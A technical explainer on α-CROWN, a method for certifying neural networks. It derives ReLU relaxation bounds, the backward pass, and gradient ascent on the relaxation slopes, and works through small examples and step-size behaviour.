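# Gradient-based optimization of ReLU relaxation slopes in α-CROWN

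## What does the verifier bound, and where does a free slope appear?

α-CROWN is an algorithm for neural network verification, the field that tries to prove statements about what a neural network does on every input in a region, where ordinary testing covers only a sample. Given a network and a region, α-CROWN computes a number that provably lies at or below the network's output everywhere in that region. To get there it replaces the bent parts of the network with straight lines. Some of these lines may have any slope from 0 to 1 without spoiling the proof, and α-CROWN searches for the slopes that push the final number as high as possible. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, proposed the search. The method it extends, CROWN, comes from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and sets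 the same slopes by a fixed rule.

Interest in such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but which a classifier puts in the wrong class. Testing cannot rule them out because there are too many possible inputs. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a handwritten digit image with 784 pixels. Even if each pixel can take only two values, there are 2^784 images to test.

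### The verification problem

Let f be a network that takes a list of numbers x and returns a single number. Fix an input x₀ and a radius ε, and let C be the box of all x whose every coordinate lies within ε of the same coordinate of x₀. The verification problem is to prove that

f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in C.

A classifier has one output per class, so we first reduce it to a network with one output. To show that no input in the box changes the predicted class from c to t, we define f as the score of c minus the score of t. The subtraction is linear, so it merges into the last layer of weights. Each rival class t gives a separate problem.

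*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also uses this form of property for controllers of physical systems. There x is the system's state, and f measures how much a chosen energy-like quantity falls in one time step. If f stays positive over the right set of states, the system settles down.

Proving f(x) ≥ 0 on C means showing that the minimum of f over C is not negative. Finding that minimum exactly is NP-complete for the networks considered here, and it can be slow in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex, an exact solver of the time, could take several hours on one input for a network with 300 neurons.

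CROWN and α-CROWN compute only a certified lower bound, a number that is at most f(x) for every x in C. If the bound is zero or more, the property holds. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the network may violate the property somewhere in C or the bound may be too low. A method is sound if its bounds and its "verified" answers are always true, and complete if it can decide whether any given property holds, given enough time. CROWN is sound but not complete. Verifiers restore completeness through branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one.

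Soundness here assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round their results. Singh and colleagues designed their system, DeepPoly, to stay sound under floating-point arithmetic, and they point out that Reluplex and Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, do not.

### Two lines around a ReLU

The networks being verified alternate between linear layers and ReLUs. A linear layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds constants (biases). Each resulting value z, called the neuron's pre-activation, then passes through the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with 0. Linear layers are easy to reason about exactly, so the difficulty comes entirely from the ReLUs.

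Suppose that for some neuron we have intermediate bounds, two numbers l and u with l ≤ z ≤ u for every x in C. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged on the whole box. If u ≤ 0, its output is 0 on the whole box. Such a neuron is stable, and replacing it by z or by 0 costs nothing. The remaining case, l < 0 < u, is an unstable ReLU: it may be on or off depending on x, and no single straight line reproduces it. CROWN encloses it between two lines instead:

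αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u−l) · z − ul/(u−l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The lower line is valid for every such α, and the proof takes two lines:

- If z ≥ 0, then αz ≤ z = ReLU(z), because α ≤ 1.
- If z < 0, then αz ≤ 0 = ReLU(z), because α ≥ 0.

The upper line meets the ReLU at (l, 0) and (u, u). Since the ReLU is convex, it lies below this line between those points.

Only the lower line has a free slope. Zhang and colleagues also allow steeper upper lines through (l, 0), but the chord lies at or below every other valid upper line over the whole interval from l to u, so there is never a reason to use another. Raising α brings the lower line closer to the ReLU where z is positive but moves it further away where z is negative, so no value of α is best on both sides of zero.

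We also lose nothing by considering only lines through the origin. Any valid lower line az + b has b ≤ 0, because ReLU(0) = 0. If a is between 0 and 1, raising the line until b = 0 keeps it valid and improves it everywhere. On the whole interval, a valid line steeper than 1 lies at or below the line z, and a valid line with a negative slope lies at or below the line 0, both of which pass through the origin.

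One could also keep both extreme lower lines, z and 0. Together with the chord, they enclose a triangle, the tightest convex region around a single unstable ReLU, and a linear-programming solver can use all three constraints at once. Singh and colleagues explain that their method keeps only one lower line because, with two per neuron, the number of constraints can grow very quickly as the analysis moves through the layers. Keeping only one line means that its slope has to be chosen.

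### The backward pass

CROWN turns these local lines into a bound on f by working backward from the output to the input. At each stage, it bounds f(x) from below by a weighted sum of the current layer's values plus a constant. The quantity being bounded is called the target, which here is f itself.

1. Start at the output. The last layer is linear, so f is exactly a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs plus a bias. The weights are the first set of coefficients.
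2. Pass through the ReLUs. Consider one neuron whose ReLU output has coefficient A. To keep the inequality true, each term A·ReLU(z) needs a replacement that is no larger. If A is positive, a lower line for the ReLU does this. If A is negative, multiplication reverses the inequality, and only an upper line will do.
3. Pass through the linear layer. Each z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias. Substituting that sum multiplies the row of coefficients by the weight matrix and adds the coefficients times the biases to the constant. This step is exact.
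4. Repeat the ReLU step and the linear step until only the input x remains.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, state the ReLU step as a lemma. Its cases are:

| Neuron | Coefficient A on ReLU(z) | New coefficient on z | Added to the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | any | A | 0 |
| u ≤ 0 | any | 0 | 0 |
| l < 0 < u | A ≥ 0 | αA | 0 |
| l < 0 < u | A < 0 | A · u/(u−l) | −A · ul/(u−l) |

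The last entry in the table is always negative, so every unstable neuron with a negative coefficient lowers the constant by a definite amount.

At the end of the pass stands a linear function of the input, f(x) ≥ a·x + c, which holds for every x in the box. Its minimum over the box needs no solver. Each coordinate acts on its own, so one takes the smallest allowed value where the coefficient is positive and the largest where it is negative. For a box of radius ε around x₀ this gives the certified lower bound

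a·x₀ − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) + c.

The lower bound is sound for any slopes between 0 and 1, because the linear steps are equalities and each ReLU step replaces terms with something no larger. A poor choice of slopes can make the bound too loose to be useful.

As the table shows, a slope α enters a lower bound on f only at an unstable ReLU whose coefficient is positive. Where the coefficient is negative, the pass uses the chord instead. An upper bound on f is a negated lower bound on −f, so the roles of positive and negative coefficients swap.

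In networks with several hidden layers, the coefficient on an early neuron is a sum of terms that have already passed through the later ReLUs, so it depends on the later neurons' slopes. Changing a slope near the output can therefore flip the sign of a coefficient nearer the input, which changes whether that earlier neuron has a free slope.

The pass needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can start. These usually come from running the same procedure layer by layer from the input, with the neuron's pre-activation z as the target and then with −z. In the first hidden layer the bounds are exact, because z is still a linear function of x. Interval arithmetic takes less computation. It pushes a range for each neuron forward through the network and ignores that neurons share inputs. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues,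 2019) uses intervals for the hidden layers and one CROWN pass for the output, because training requires computing bounds repeatedly.

### The fixed rule for α

Before α-CROWN, verifiers chose each slope by a formula. CROWN sets α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, and DeepPoly follows the same idea. Both papers justify this choice as minimizing the area between the relaxation and the ReLU.

The calculation is short. To the left of zero, the gap between αz and the ReLU is a triangle of area αl²/2. To the right it is a triangle of area (1−α)u²/2. The total,

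½ · (αl² + (1−α)u²),

is a straight-line function of α, so its smallest value over the range from 0 to 1 falls at one of the ends. When the neuron is mostly on (u larger than |l|), the best end is 1, and when it is mostly off, the best end is 0. This is why the rule never produces an intermediate slope.

When u = |l|, every slope leaves the same area and the rule has nothing to go on. CROWN takes 1 in that case and DeepPoly takes 0. The difference sounds trivial, but a small network from Singh and colleagues' paper shows that it can decide whether a proof succeeds. The network has two inputs p and q, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden layers:

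- first pre-activations: z₁ = p + q and z₂ = p − q, both between −2 and 2
- second pre-activations: z₃ = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)
- outputs: y₁ = ReLU(z₃) + ReLU(z₄) + 1 and y₂ = ReLU(z₄)

The task is to prove that y₁ is always larger than y₂. Bounding the outputs separately fails because DeepPoly finds y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 2, which only gives y₁ − y₂ ≥ −1. Merging the subtraction into the last layer removes ReLU(z₄), and the target becomes ReLU(z₃) + 1.

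Both first-layer neurons are ties. With slope 0, the pass gives z₃ ≥ 0, so the neuron at z₃ is stable, and the final bound is 1, which is also the true minimum. With slope 1, it gives z₃ ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2p, which can be as low as −2. The upper bound on z₃ is 3, so the neuron now counts as unstable, and the area rule assigns it slope 1 as well. The final bound is 2p + 1, which can be as low as −1, so the proof fails.

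Slope 0 is not the safer choice in general. For example, the minimum of ReLU(x) − x on the interval from −1 to 1 is 0. Slope 1 gives this exact value as the lower bound, while slope 0 gives −1.

The area rule is applied to each neuron separately and counts every z between l and u equally, but the certified bound depends on the corner of the input box where the final linear function is smallest. That corner depends on the weights of the whole network.

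### Two identical neurons

The smallest case in which both fixed slopes fail has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons that each receive x itself. The output subtracts one from the other:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

This is 0 for every x, so the true minimum is 0. Both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so they are unstable, and the area rule ties between lower slopes 0 and 1. The upper line is x/2 + 1/2.

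Now run the backward pass. The first neuron has coefficient +1, so the lower line αx replaces it. The second has coefficient −1, so the upper line replaces it. There are two unstable neurons but only one free slope. The result is

f(x) ≥ αx − (x/2 + 1/2) = (α − 0.5)x − 0.5,

and minimizing over x between −1 and 1 gives the certified lower bound

−|α − 0.5| − 0.5.

CROWN's choice, α = 1, gives a lower bound of −1, reached at x = −1. The lower line for the first neuron is −1 there, but a ReLU output can't be negative. DeepPoly's choice, α = 0, also gives −1, this time at x = 1, where the lower line for the first neuron is 0 but its real output is 1. Interval arithmetic gives the same bound, since each ReLU output is between 0 and 1 and their difference is therefore at least −1.

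The formula reaches its maximum of −0.5 at α = 0.5, halfway between the two values the area rule allows. Tuning the slope can raise the lower bound to −0.5, but no α closes the remaining gap to the true minimum of 0.

Fast-Lin gets the better value here without tuning. Its lower line is parallel to the chord, with slope u/(u−l), which is 0.5 for these neurons. It generally does worse than CROWN, though. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods in their CROWN paper by the largest radius ε each certified, averaged over 100 test images with randomly chosen rival classes. On a four-layer network for handwritten digits with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN's radius was 19 to 21% larger, depending on how they measured distance. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it was 26% larger.

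## How does gradient ascent tune the slopes?

With two neurons and one free slope, a short formula gives the best value, but there is no such formula for a network with thousands of unstable ReLUs. The slopes in such a network also interact, because a slope near the output changes the coefficients that reach earlier neurons. α-CROWN therefore treats the certified lower bound as a function of the slopes and raises it by gradient ascent. It computes how the bound changes with each slope, moves every slope a little in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. Neural networks learn their weights in nearly the same way, but here the weights stay fixed and only the slopes change.

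### The quantity to maximize

For now, suppose that the intermediate bounds l and u are fixed numbers for every hidden neuron. (α-CROWN can tune these too, but the slopes are easier to follow while the limits stay put.) Let α stand for the whole list of slopes, one for each unstable ReLU. A backward pass with these slopes ends in a linear function of the input,

L(x, α) = a(α)·x + c(α),

whose smallest value over the box is the certified lower bound. As a function of the slopes, that bound is

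g(α) = a(α)·x₀ − ε(|a₁(α)| + … + |aₙ(α)|) + c(α).

α-CROWN looks for the slopes that make g as large as possible:

max over α in [0, 1] of min over x in C of L(x, α).

The minimum is over inputs because the bound has to hold for the worst input, and the maximum is over slopes because the verifier may choose them freely. The inner problem has the closed-form answer above, so the search is only over α. The inner problem also has a closed form for some regions other than boxes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for balls around x₀. For a Euclidean ball, the sum of absolute values becomes the Euclidean length of the vector a.

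The procedure for an upper bound on f is symmetric. The backward pass produces a linear function U(x, α) that lies at or above f, and the search chooses α to minimize the largest value of U on the box.

In the original paper, Xu and colleagues' formula for the lower bound has a minimum over α where it needs a maximum, and their formula for the upper bound has the opposite error. These are almost certainly misprints, because the surrounding text describes tightening the bounds and Wang and colleagues print the maximum. The misprinted lower-bound formula would still give a valid bound, since every α does, but it would be the loosest one available. For the two identical neurons, it gives −1 instead of −0.5.

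### The procedure

A run of α-CROWN on one target goes as follows.

1. Find l and u for every hidden neuron, and with them the list of unstable ReLUs.
2. Run ordinary CROWN and record the slope, 0 or 1, that the area rule assigns to each unstable ReLU. These are the starting values.
3. Run the backward pass with the current slopes and minimize the resulting linear function over the box. This gives g(α). If it is the highest value so far, keep it.
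4. Differentiate g with respect to every slope.
5. Add to each slope its derivative times a step size η.
6. Clip the slopes: anything below 0 becomes 0, and anything above 1 becomes 1.
7. Go back to step 3, and stop when the kept bound reaches zero, when it no longer improves, or when the allotted number of steps runs out.

This is called "projected" gradient ascent because clipping moves a point that has left the permitted set back to the nearest point inside it. The permitted set depends on the activation function. Le and colleagues verify a neural decoder that reconstructs images sent over a radio link. The decoder uses PReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a learned number p, whereas a ReLU returns 0 for them. If p is below 1, a line through the origin never rises above the PReLU when its slope is between p and 1, so slopes are clipped to that interval. Setting p = 0 gives the ReLU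 interval, 0 to 1.

The most detailed account of the loop comes from *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026), which presents Luna, a C++ implementation of α-CROWN. Luna first propagates intervals through the network to find neurons that may be unstable, then tightens the intervals with CROWN passes. It creates slopes only for unstable neurons, each when a backward pass first reaches it. At every iteration, Luna discards the old bounds and reruns the whole CROWN analysis with the new slopes. Its underlying software library minimizes by convention, so Luna minimizes the negative of the sum of the lower bounds over all outputs, which is equivalent to maximizing the sum. This explains why papers often write "gradient descent" for a procedure that raises a bound.

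Step 4 takes no special work from the programmer, because a backward pass consists of matrix products, additions and choices between two lines according to a sign, all of which libraries for training neural networks can differentiate automatically. Xu and colleagues rely on this and give no formula for the derivative. We derive the formula below because it is short and explains most of what the tuning does.

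### Why the search can stop at any step

Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a sound bound, so the search can stop at any step. Wang and colleagues note that soundness does not depend on convergence. If time runs out after three steps, the best bound so far is still valid, and it is at least as tight as CROWN's because the search started from CROWN's slopes.

A mistake in the backward pass or the clipping can produce a false proof. With α = 1.1, for example, the "lower" line passes above the ReLU at every positive z, and with α = −0.1 it passes above at every negative z. A mistake in the derivative can only loosen the bounds, because the derivative is used only to choose which slopes to try next. LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees, like those of the other leading tools, hold only up to rounding.

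An adversarial attack uses nearly the same technique to search for a violation of the property. Li and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN, the verifier built around α-CROWN, usually starts with such an attack, running projected gradient descent on the input to look for an x in the box at which the property fails. Each input the attack tries gives an upper bound on the true minimum of f, and each set of slopes α-CROWN tries gives a lower bound. Failing to find a violation doesn't prove the property, however long the attack runs, but a single set of slopes with a high enough lower bound does.

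### The derivative for one slope

Replacing every ReLU in the network with the line that the backward pass used for it gives the relaxed network. This network is linear from input to output, and its output at x equals L(x, α) because the backward pass multiplies the same lines and weights in the opposite order.

Take one unstable neuron j whose coefficient A in the backward pass is positive, so that its lower line is in use. Hold the input x fixed and let z̃ be the value that enters neuron j when x runs through the relaxed network. The neuron then outputs α·z̃, and this output reaches the end of the network multiplied by A. So

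L(x, α) = A · α · z̃ + (terms that do not contain this α).

The coefficient A depends only on the layers after neuron j, and z̃ depends only on the layers before it. A small change in α affects neither, as long as it does not flip the sign of an earlier neuron's coefficient. The derivative of L with respect to α at a fixed input is therefore A · z̃.

The bound g also involves the minimum over x. Let x* be the input where L is smallest. Its coordinate i is x₀ᵢ − ε if the final coefficient aᵢ is positive and x₀ᵢ + ε if aᵢ is negative. When no aᵢ is zero, a small enough change in α leaves all the signs as they are, so x* stays at the same corner of the box and can be held fixed while differentiating. This gives

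∂g/∂α = A · z̃(x*) if A > 0, and 0 if A ≤ 0.

The derivative is the positive coefficient on that ReLU times the neuron's value when the relaxed network is evaluated at the minimizing input. Differentiating the closed form for g gives the same result, since the derivative of −ε|aᵢ| with respect to aᵢ is −ε times the sign of aᵢ, which is the shift from x₀ to x* in coordinate i.

Since the coefficient A is positive, the derivative has the same sign as z̃(x*), the neuron's value at the worst input. If that value is positive, a steeper line through the origin is higher there, so the slope should rise. If it is negative, a flatter line is higher, so the slope should fall. The larger A is, the more this neuron matters compared with the others. CROWN's area rule uses neither the worst input nor A.

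In the first hidden layer, z̃(x*) is the neuron's real value at x*, but in later layers it usually is not, because the relaxed network has already replaced the earlier ReLUs with lines. If a neuron's coefficient is negative, the derivative with respect to its slope is zero, so the slope does not change. The coefficient can turn positive later in the search, so it makes sense to keep a slope for every unstable ReLU.

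### Kinks

The formula for the derivative fails at some points. If a final coefficient aᵢ is exactly zero, L does not depend on that input coordinate, and more than one corner of the box attains the minimum. If those corners give different values of z̃, g has a kink, where its left and right slopes differ. An earlier neuron whose coefficient is exactly zero can also cause a kink, because the backward pass changes from the lower line to the chord there. Maximization tends to lead to these points, as the two-neuron example shows.

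For a network with one hidden layer there is a clean theory. The coefficients on the ReLUs are then the output weights, which no slope affects, so for each fixed x the function L(x, α) is linear in the slopes. The bound g is the lowest of a family of linear functions, one for each x, and such a function is always concave. Suppose x* is any one of the minimizing inputs at α, and let s be the vector of derivatives that the formula gives for it. For any other list of slopes β,

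g(β) ≤ L(x*, β) = L(x*, α) + s·(β − α) = g(α) + s·(β − α).

A vector s with this property is called a supergradient. It is the slope of a plane that touches the graph of g at α and lies on or above it everywhere. At a smooth point the only supergradient is the gradient, while at a kink there are many.

A step along a supergradient does not always raise the bound, but a short enough step brings the slopes closer to the best ones. With β set to the best slopes, the inequality gives s·(β − α) ≥ g(β) − g(α) > 0, so s makes an acute angle with the direction from α to the best slopes. Clipping never moves α further from the best slopes, because they lie inside the permitted set and clipping moves α to the nearest point of that set. Because a single step can still lower g, the procedure keeps the best bound rather than the last one. The pseudocode that Le and colleagues give for α-CROWN instead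 returns the bound from the final iteration.

With two or more hidden layers, the slopes multiply one another and g need not be concave, so the argument no longer guarantees that the search approaches the best slopes. The program still computes the derivative and takes steps in the same way, and the bounds remain valid.

### The two identical neurons, tuned

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on the interval from −1 to 1 has the relaxed form

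L(x, α) = αx − (x/2 + 1/2).

CROWN starts at α = 1. The final linear function is then 0.5x − 0.5, which is smallest at x* = −1, where the bound is −1. The first neuron has coefficient 1 and value −1, so the derivative of the bound with respect to α is −1, and gradient ascent lowers α. With a step size of 0.1, α falls to 0.9 and the bound rises to −0.9. The derivative remains −1 as long as α is above 0.5, so each step lowers α by the same amount, and the fifth step brings α to 0.5 and the bound to −0.5.

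At α = 0.5 the two terms in x cancel, so L is −0.5 for every input and every x in the interval is a minimizer. The formula then gives every number from −1 to 1 as a supergradient. Since zero is one of them, no other slope gives a higher bound, by the inequality above.

The search reached 0.5 exactly only because the distance from 1 to 0.5 happens to be a whole number of steps. On a real computer, even this run would probably miss slightly, because 0.1 has no exact binary form. The table shows the same search with two other choices of step. In the last column, the step starts at 0.3 and halves every time.

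| Step | Constant 0.1: α | Bound | Constant 0.2: α | Bound | 0.3, halving: α | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.475 | −0.525 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.513 | −0.513 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.494 | −0.506 |

With a constant step of 0.2, the slope alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 forever, crossing the kink each time. At 0.6 the worst input is −1 and the derivative is −1, so the next step lowers the slope to 0.4. There the worst input is +1 and the derivative is +1, so the next step raises it back to 0.6. The bound is −0.6 at both slopes. Near the maximum of a smooth function the derivative would shrink, but here it stays the same size, so the steps do not get smaller as the slope approaches its best value.

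Shrinking the step fixes this, but the step can also shrink too quickly. Steps that start at 0.2 and halve each time add up to less than 0.4, so a search that starts at α = 1 never gets below 0.6 and again ends near −0.6. In general, a step that starts at η and shrinks by a factor r each time can move a slope by at most η/(1 − r) times the largest derivative along the way.

### Repairing a failed proof

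The DeepPoly example, in which slopes of 1 made the proof fail, shows how the formula applies across two hidden layers. In that example, z₁ = p + q, z₂ = p − q and z₃ = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), and the target is ReLU(z₃) + 1. We fix the intermediate bounds that CROWN found, so z₃ remains unstable, and tune the three slopes α₁, α₂ and α₃.

All three coefficients are positive, so every neuron uses its lower line. The linear function at the end of the backward pass is

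α₃(α₁ + α₂)p + α₃(α₁ − α₂)q + 1.

At the start all slopes are 1, and the linear lower bound is 2p + 1, which is minimized at p = −1. The input q has coefficient zero, so any q is a minimizer. We take q = 0, as automatic differentiation effectively does when it treats the derivative of |a| at zero as zero. At this input the relaxed network gives z₁ = −1, z₂ = −1 and z₃ = −2. The coefficient on ReLU(z₃) is 1, and the coefficients on the first-layer ReLUs are both α₃ = 1. Each slope's derivative is its ReLU's coefficient times the corresponding z, which gives −1 for α₁, −1 for α₂ and −2 for α₃.

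The first two slopes stay equal throughout, so the q term stays at zero and the bound is 1 − 2α₁α₃. With a constant step of 0.1:

| Step | α₁ = α₂ | α₃ | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.758 | 0.456 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.663 | 0 | 1 |

The third step proves the property, so a verifier that only has to prove it would stop there. If it continues, the seventh step would take α₃ to about −0.11, but clipping sets it to 0, and the bound then equals the true minimum.

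The first-layer slopes stall at about 0.66 because their derivative is −α₃, which shrinks in magnitude as α₃ falls. Once α₃ is 0, nothing from the first layer reaches the output, so those slopes no longer matter. Many combinations of slopes across layers therefore give the same bound. For example, lowering α₁ and α₂ to 0 while leaving α₃ at 1 would also have given a lower bound of 1.

Choosing a different initial minimizer changes the path of the ascent. With q = 1, the relaxed values are z₁ = 0 and z₂ = −2, so the first step leaves α₁ at 1 and changes α₂ and α₃ to 0.8. The bound rises to −0.6 instead of −0.44. Both bounds are valid, and the search continues from either one.

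### Step sizes in practice

Published descriptions don't specify many of these choices. Xu and colleagues take 100 gradient steps for the first bound on a problem and fewer for each case inside branch and bound, where they also stop early once the bound is positive or no longer improves. They don't specify an optimizer or a learning rate, the usual term for the step size η. In LeCates and Wu's experiments, both Luna and auto_LiRPA, the Python library that computes the bounds for α,β-CROWN, run 20 iterations with a learning rate of 0.5, and Luna lowers the rate after every iteration.

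A learning rate of 0.5 is large for a slope confined between 0 and 1. Plain gradient ascent at this rate would solve both examples above in one step, but that depends on the scale of the network. Multiplying the two-neuron network by 10 gives f(x) = 10·ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(x). The derivative at α = 1 is now −10, so a step takes the slope to −4, and clipping sets it to 0. There the derivative is +10, and the next step, after clipping, returns the slope to 1. The slope keeps alternating between 0 and 1, which both give a bound of −10, while α = 0.5 would give −5. A decaying learning rate prevents this, as does an optimizer that rescales each slope's step by the size of its recent derivatives. Reproducing a result therefore requires knowing the optimizer and decay schedule as well as the learning rate.

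Identical iteration counts and learning rates do not lead to identical bounds either. LeCates and Wu compared Luna and auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of test problems from VNN-COMP 2025, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, measuring the average distance between the upper and lower bounds on the outputs. In the runs without a graphics processor, Luna's intervals were narrower on five sets, equal on four and wider on two. The gap was under 3% on most sets. It was largest, at about 10%, on a set of networks that approximate controllers, where the average width was 43.44 for Luna and 48.53 for auto_LiRPA. LeCates and Wu attribute this largely to implementation choices that the α-CROWN algorithm does not prescribe, including a rule that stops hidden-layer bounds from getting looser during tuning. They compared whole programs, so the results do not show how much each choice contributed.

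### Where the method came from

Earlier work had already tightened the relaxation by choosing better lines, and Xu and colleagues cite Dvijotham and others (2018) and *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu and others, 2019) among the examples. They also rely on a result from Salman and others (2019) that connects the slopes to the LP bound, which is the optimum of a linear program that uses the full triangle around each unstable ReLU. The slopes correspond to the variables of that program's dual, a companion problem in which every feasible point gives a lower bound. With the intermediate bounds fixed, the best slopes therefore give the same bound as the linear program, so Xu and colleagues had a reason to expect that tuning the slopes would tighten the bounds.

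Xu and colleagues' contribution was to make the tuning part of a complete verifier. Most complete verifiers of the time called a linear-programming solver for each case in branch and bound, which was slow and hard to run in parallel. They replaced most of those calls with backward passes and a few gradient steps on a graphics processor, handling many cases at a time. They also used gradients to tune the slopes that determine the hidden layers' bounds, which a linear program with fixed bounds cannot do.

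Xu and colleagues compare their method with two similar lines of work from 2020. Müller and others had written a fast version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, but in a low-level language that made gradients with respect to the slopes hard to obtain. Bunel and others tightened bounds on graphics processors using Lagrangian decomposition, which according to Xu and colleagues typically needs hundreds of iterations for a single case.

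The name α-CROWN came after the method, which Xu and colleagues call "optimized LiRPA". LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, their term for the family that includes CROWN and DeepPoly. The β-CROWN paper, by many of the same people, appeared in 2021 and added a second set of tunable numbers, β, to account for the splits that branch and bound makes. In a later version of that paper, Wang and colleagues say that people sometimes called the earlier method α-CROWN. By 2026 this was the usual name. Le and colleagues use it without explanation, as do LeCates and Wu, who also write "parameterized CROWN".

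## Why does each output, and each hidden neuron, need its own slopes?

Verifiers usually need many bounds on the same network. Verifying a classifier takes one for each rival class, and every hidden neuron needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The same unstable ReLU affects many of these bounds, and the slope that is best for one can be poor for another. α-CROWN therefore keeps separate slopes for each output and hidden neuron it bounds.

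α-CROWN can use different slopes for different bounds because a slope is part of the proof of one bound, not a fixed property of the neuron like a weight. One proof may replace ReLU(z) with 0.5z and another with 0. Neither line rises above the ReLU, so both bounds hold for every x in the box.

### Two outputs that use the same ReLU

Take the network with two identical neurons again, where x lies between −1 and 1 and both neurons receive x. Its output was the difference of the two ReLUs, which we now call d. Add a second output r, which is the first neuron's ReLU alone:

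d(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

r(x) = ReLU(x)

Let α be the slope for the first neuron. That neuron has coefficient +1 in both outputs, so both backward passes use its lower line αx. The bound on d is the one from before, and the bound on r is the minimum of αx, which falls at x = −1:

d ≥ −|α − 0.5| − 0.5

r ≥ −α

| Slope of the first neuron | Bound on d | Bound on r | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both outputs | −1 | 0 | −1 |
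| 0.25 for both outputs | −0.75 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 0.5 for both outputs | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 1 for both outputs | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.5 for d, 0 for r | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

With one shared slope, the bounds on d and r never sum to more than −1. When α is between 0 and 0.5, increasing it raises the bound on d and lowers the bound on r by the same amount.

The two outputs conflict because the derivative is A · z̃(x*) and their worst inputs x* differ, although the coefficient A is 1 for both. For r, x* is −1 at every positive slope, so the derivative is −1. For d, x* is +1 whenever α is below 0.5, so the derivative is +1. Gradient ascent on the sum of the two bounds, starting from a shared α = 1 with a step size of 0.1, moves to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, then stops because the derivatives cancel. The final bounds are −0.6 on d and −0.4 on r.

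Sharing a slope between outputs can also make a proof fail. Suppose the properties to verify are d(x) + 0.6 ≥ 0 and r(x) + 0.3 ≥ 0, both of which are true. The proof for d needs α between 0.4 and 0.6, while the proof for r needs α at or below 0.3, so no single slope proves both. A verifier could prove both by running the search twice, once per output, but it would then be using separate slopes.

The value 0.5 helps d only because αx cancels the x/2 in the second neuron's chord. If the neurons in a layer could take any combination of values within their limits, there would be no such cancellation to tune for, and slope 0 would be best for every target. A ReLU with a positive coefficient would then contribute at least 0, and it would reach 0 whenever its neuron was off. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows more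 generally that the best lines in α-CROWN's family lose no tightness over a box of pre-activations. But real neurons share inputs, and how their lines cancel depends on the coefficients, which are different for each target.

### Nine wrong labels, nine targets

A handwritten-digit classifier has ten classes, so proving that no input in the box changes the label requires bounding nine score differences, one for each wrong label. Each difference is a separate target.

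Software stacks the differences in a matrix with one row per target. Each row has +1 in the column of the correct class and −1 in the column of one rival class. As LeCates and Wu describe, Luna appends this matrix to the network as a final linear layer, so a single backward pass handles all nine rows. If the user specifies no property, Luna uses the identity matrix and bounds each output separately.

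Different output rows can put different coefficients on the same ReLU. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer feeds the correct class with weight 2 and two rival classes with weights 1 and 5. Its coefficient is 2 − 1 = 1 against the first rival and 2 − 5 = −3 against the second. The neuron has a slope to tune only in the first row, where its coefficient is positive. Because the two rows use different lines for this neuron, their coefficients on earlier layers also differ.

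The proof needs all nine bounds to be non-negative, so the lowest one determines whether it succeeds. According to Li and colleagues, when several conditions must all hold, α,β-CROWN considers each one separately and reports success only when it has certified them all. Other properties need only one of several conditions to hold, such as "either the state is outside the trigger region or the safety condition holds" in control. For these, one sufficiently high bound verifies the whole region, and the other targets no longer matter.

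In their experiments, Xu and colleagues chose one wrong label per image in advance. Each problem therefore had a single output target, so their reported speedups don't measure the effect of using separate slopes for different outputs.

### Tuning many targets together

Separate slopes do not require separate runs. Let α⁽ᵗ⁾ be the list of slopes for target t and gₜ its certified lower bound. The program maximizes the sum

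G = g₁(α⁽¹⁾) + g₂(α⁽²⁾) + … + g₉(α⁽⁹⁾).

If the intermediate bounds are fixed numbers, each list appears in only one term. The derivative of G with respect to a slope in α⁽ᵗ⁾ is therefore the derivative of gₜ alone:

∂G/∂αⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾ = Aⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾ · z̃ⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾(x*ₜ) if Aⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾ > 0, and 0 otherwise.

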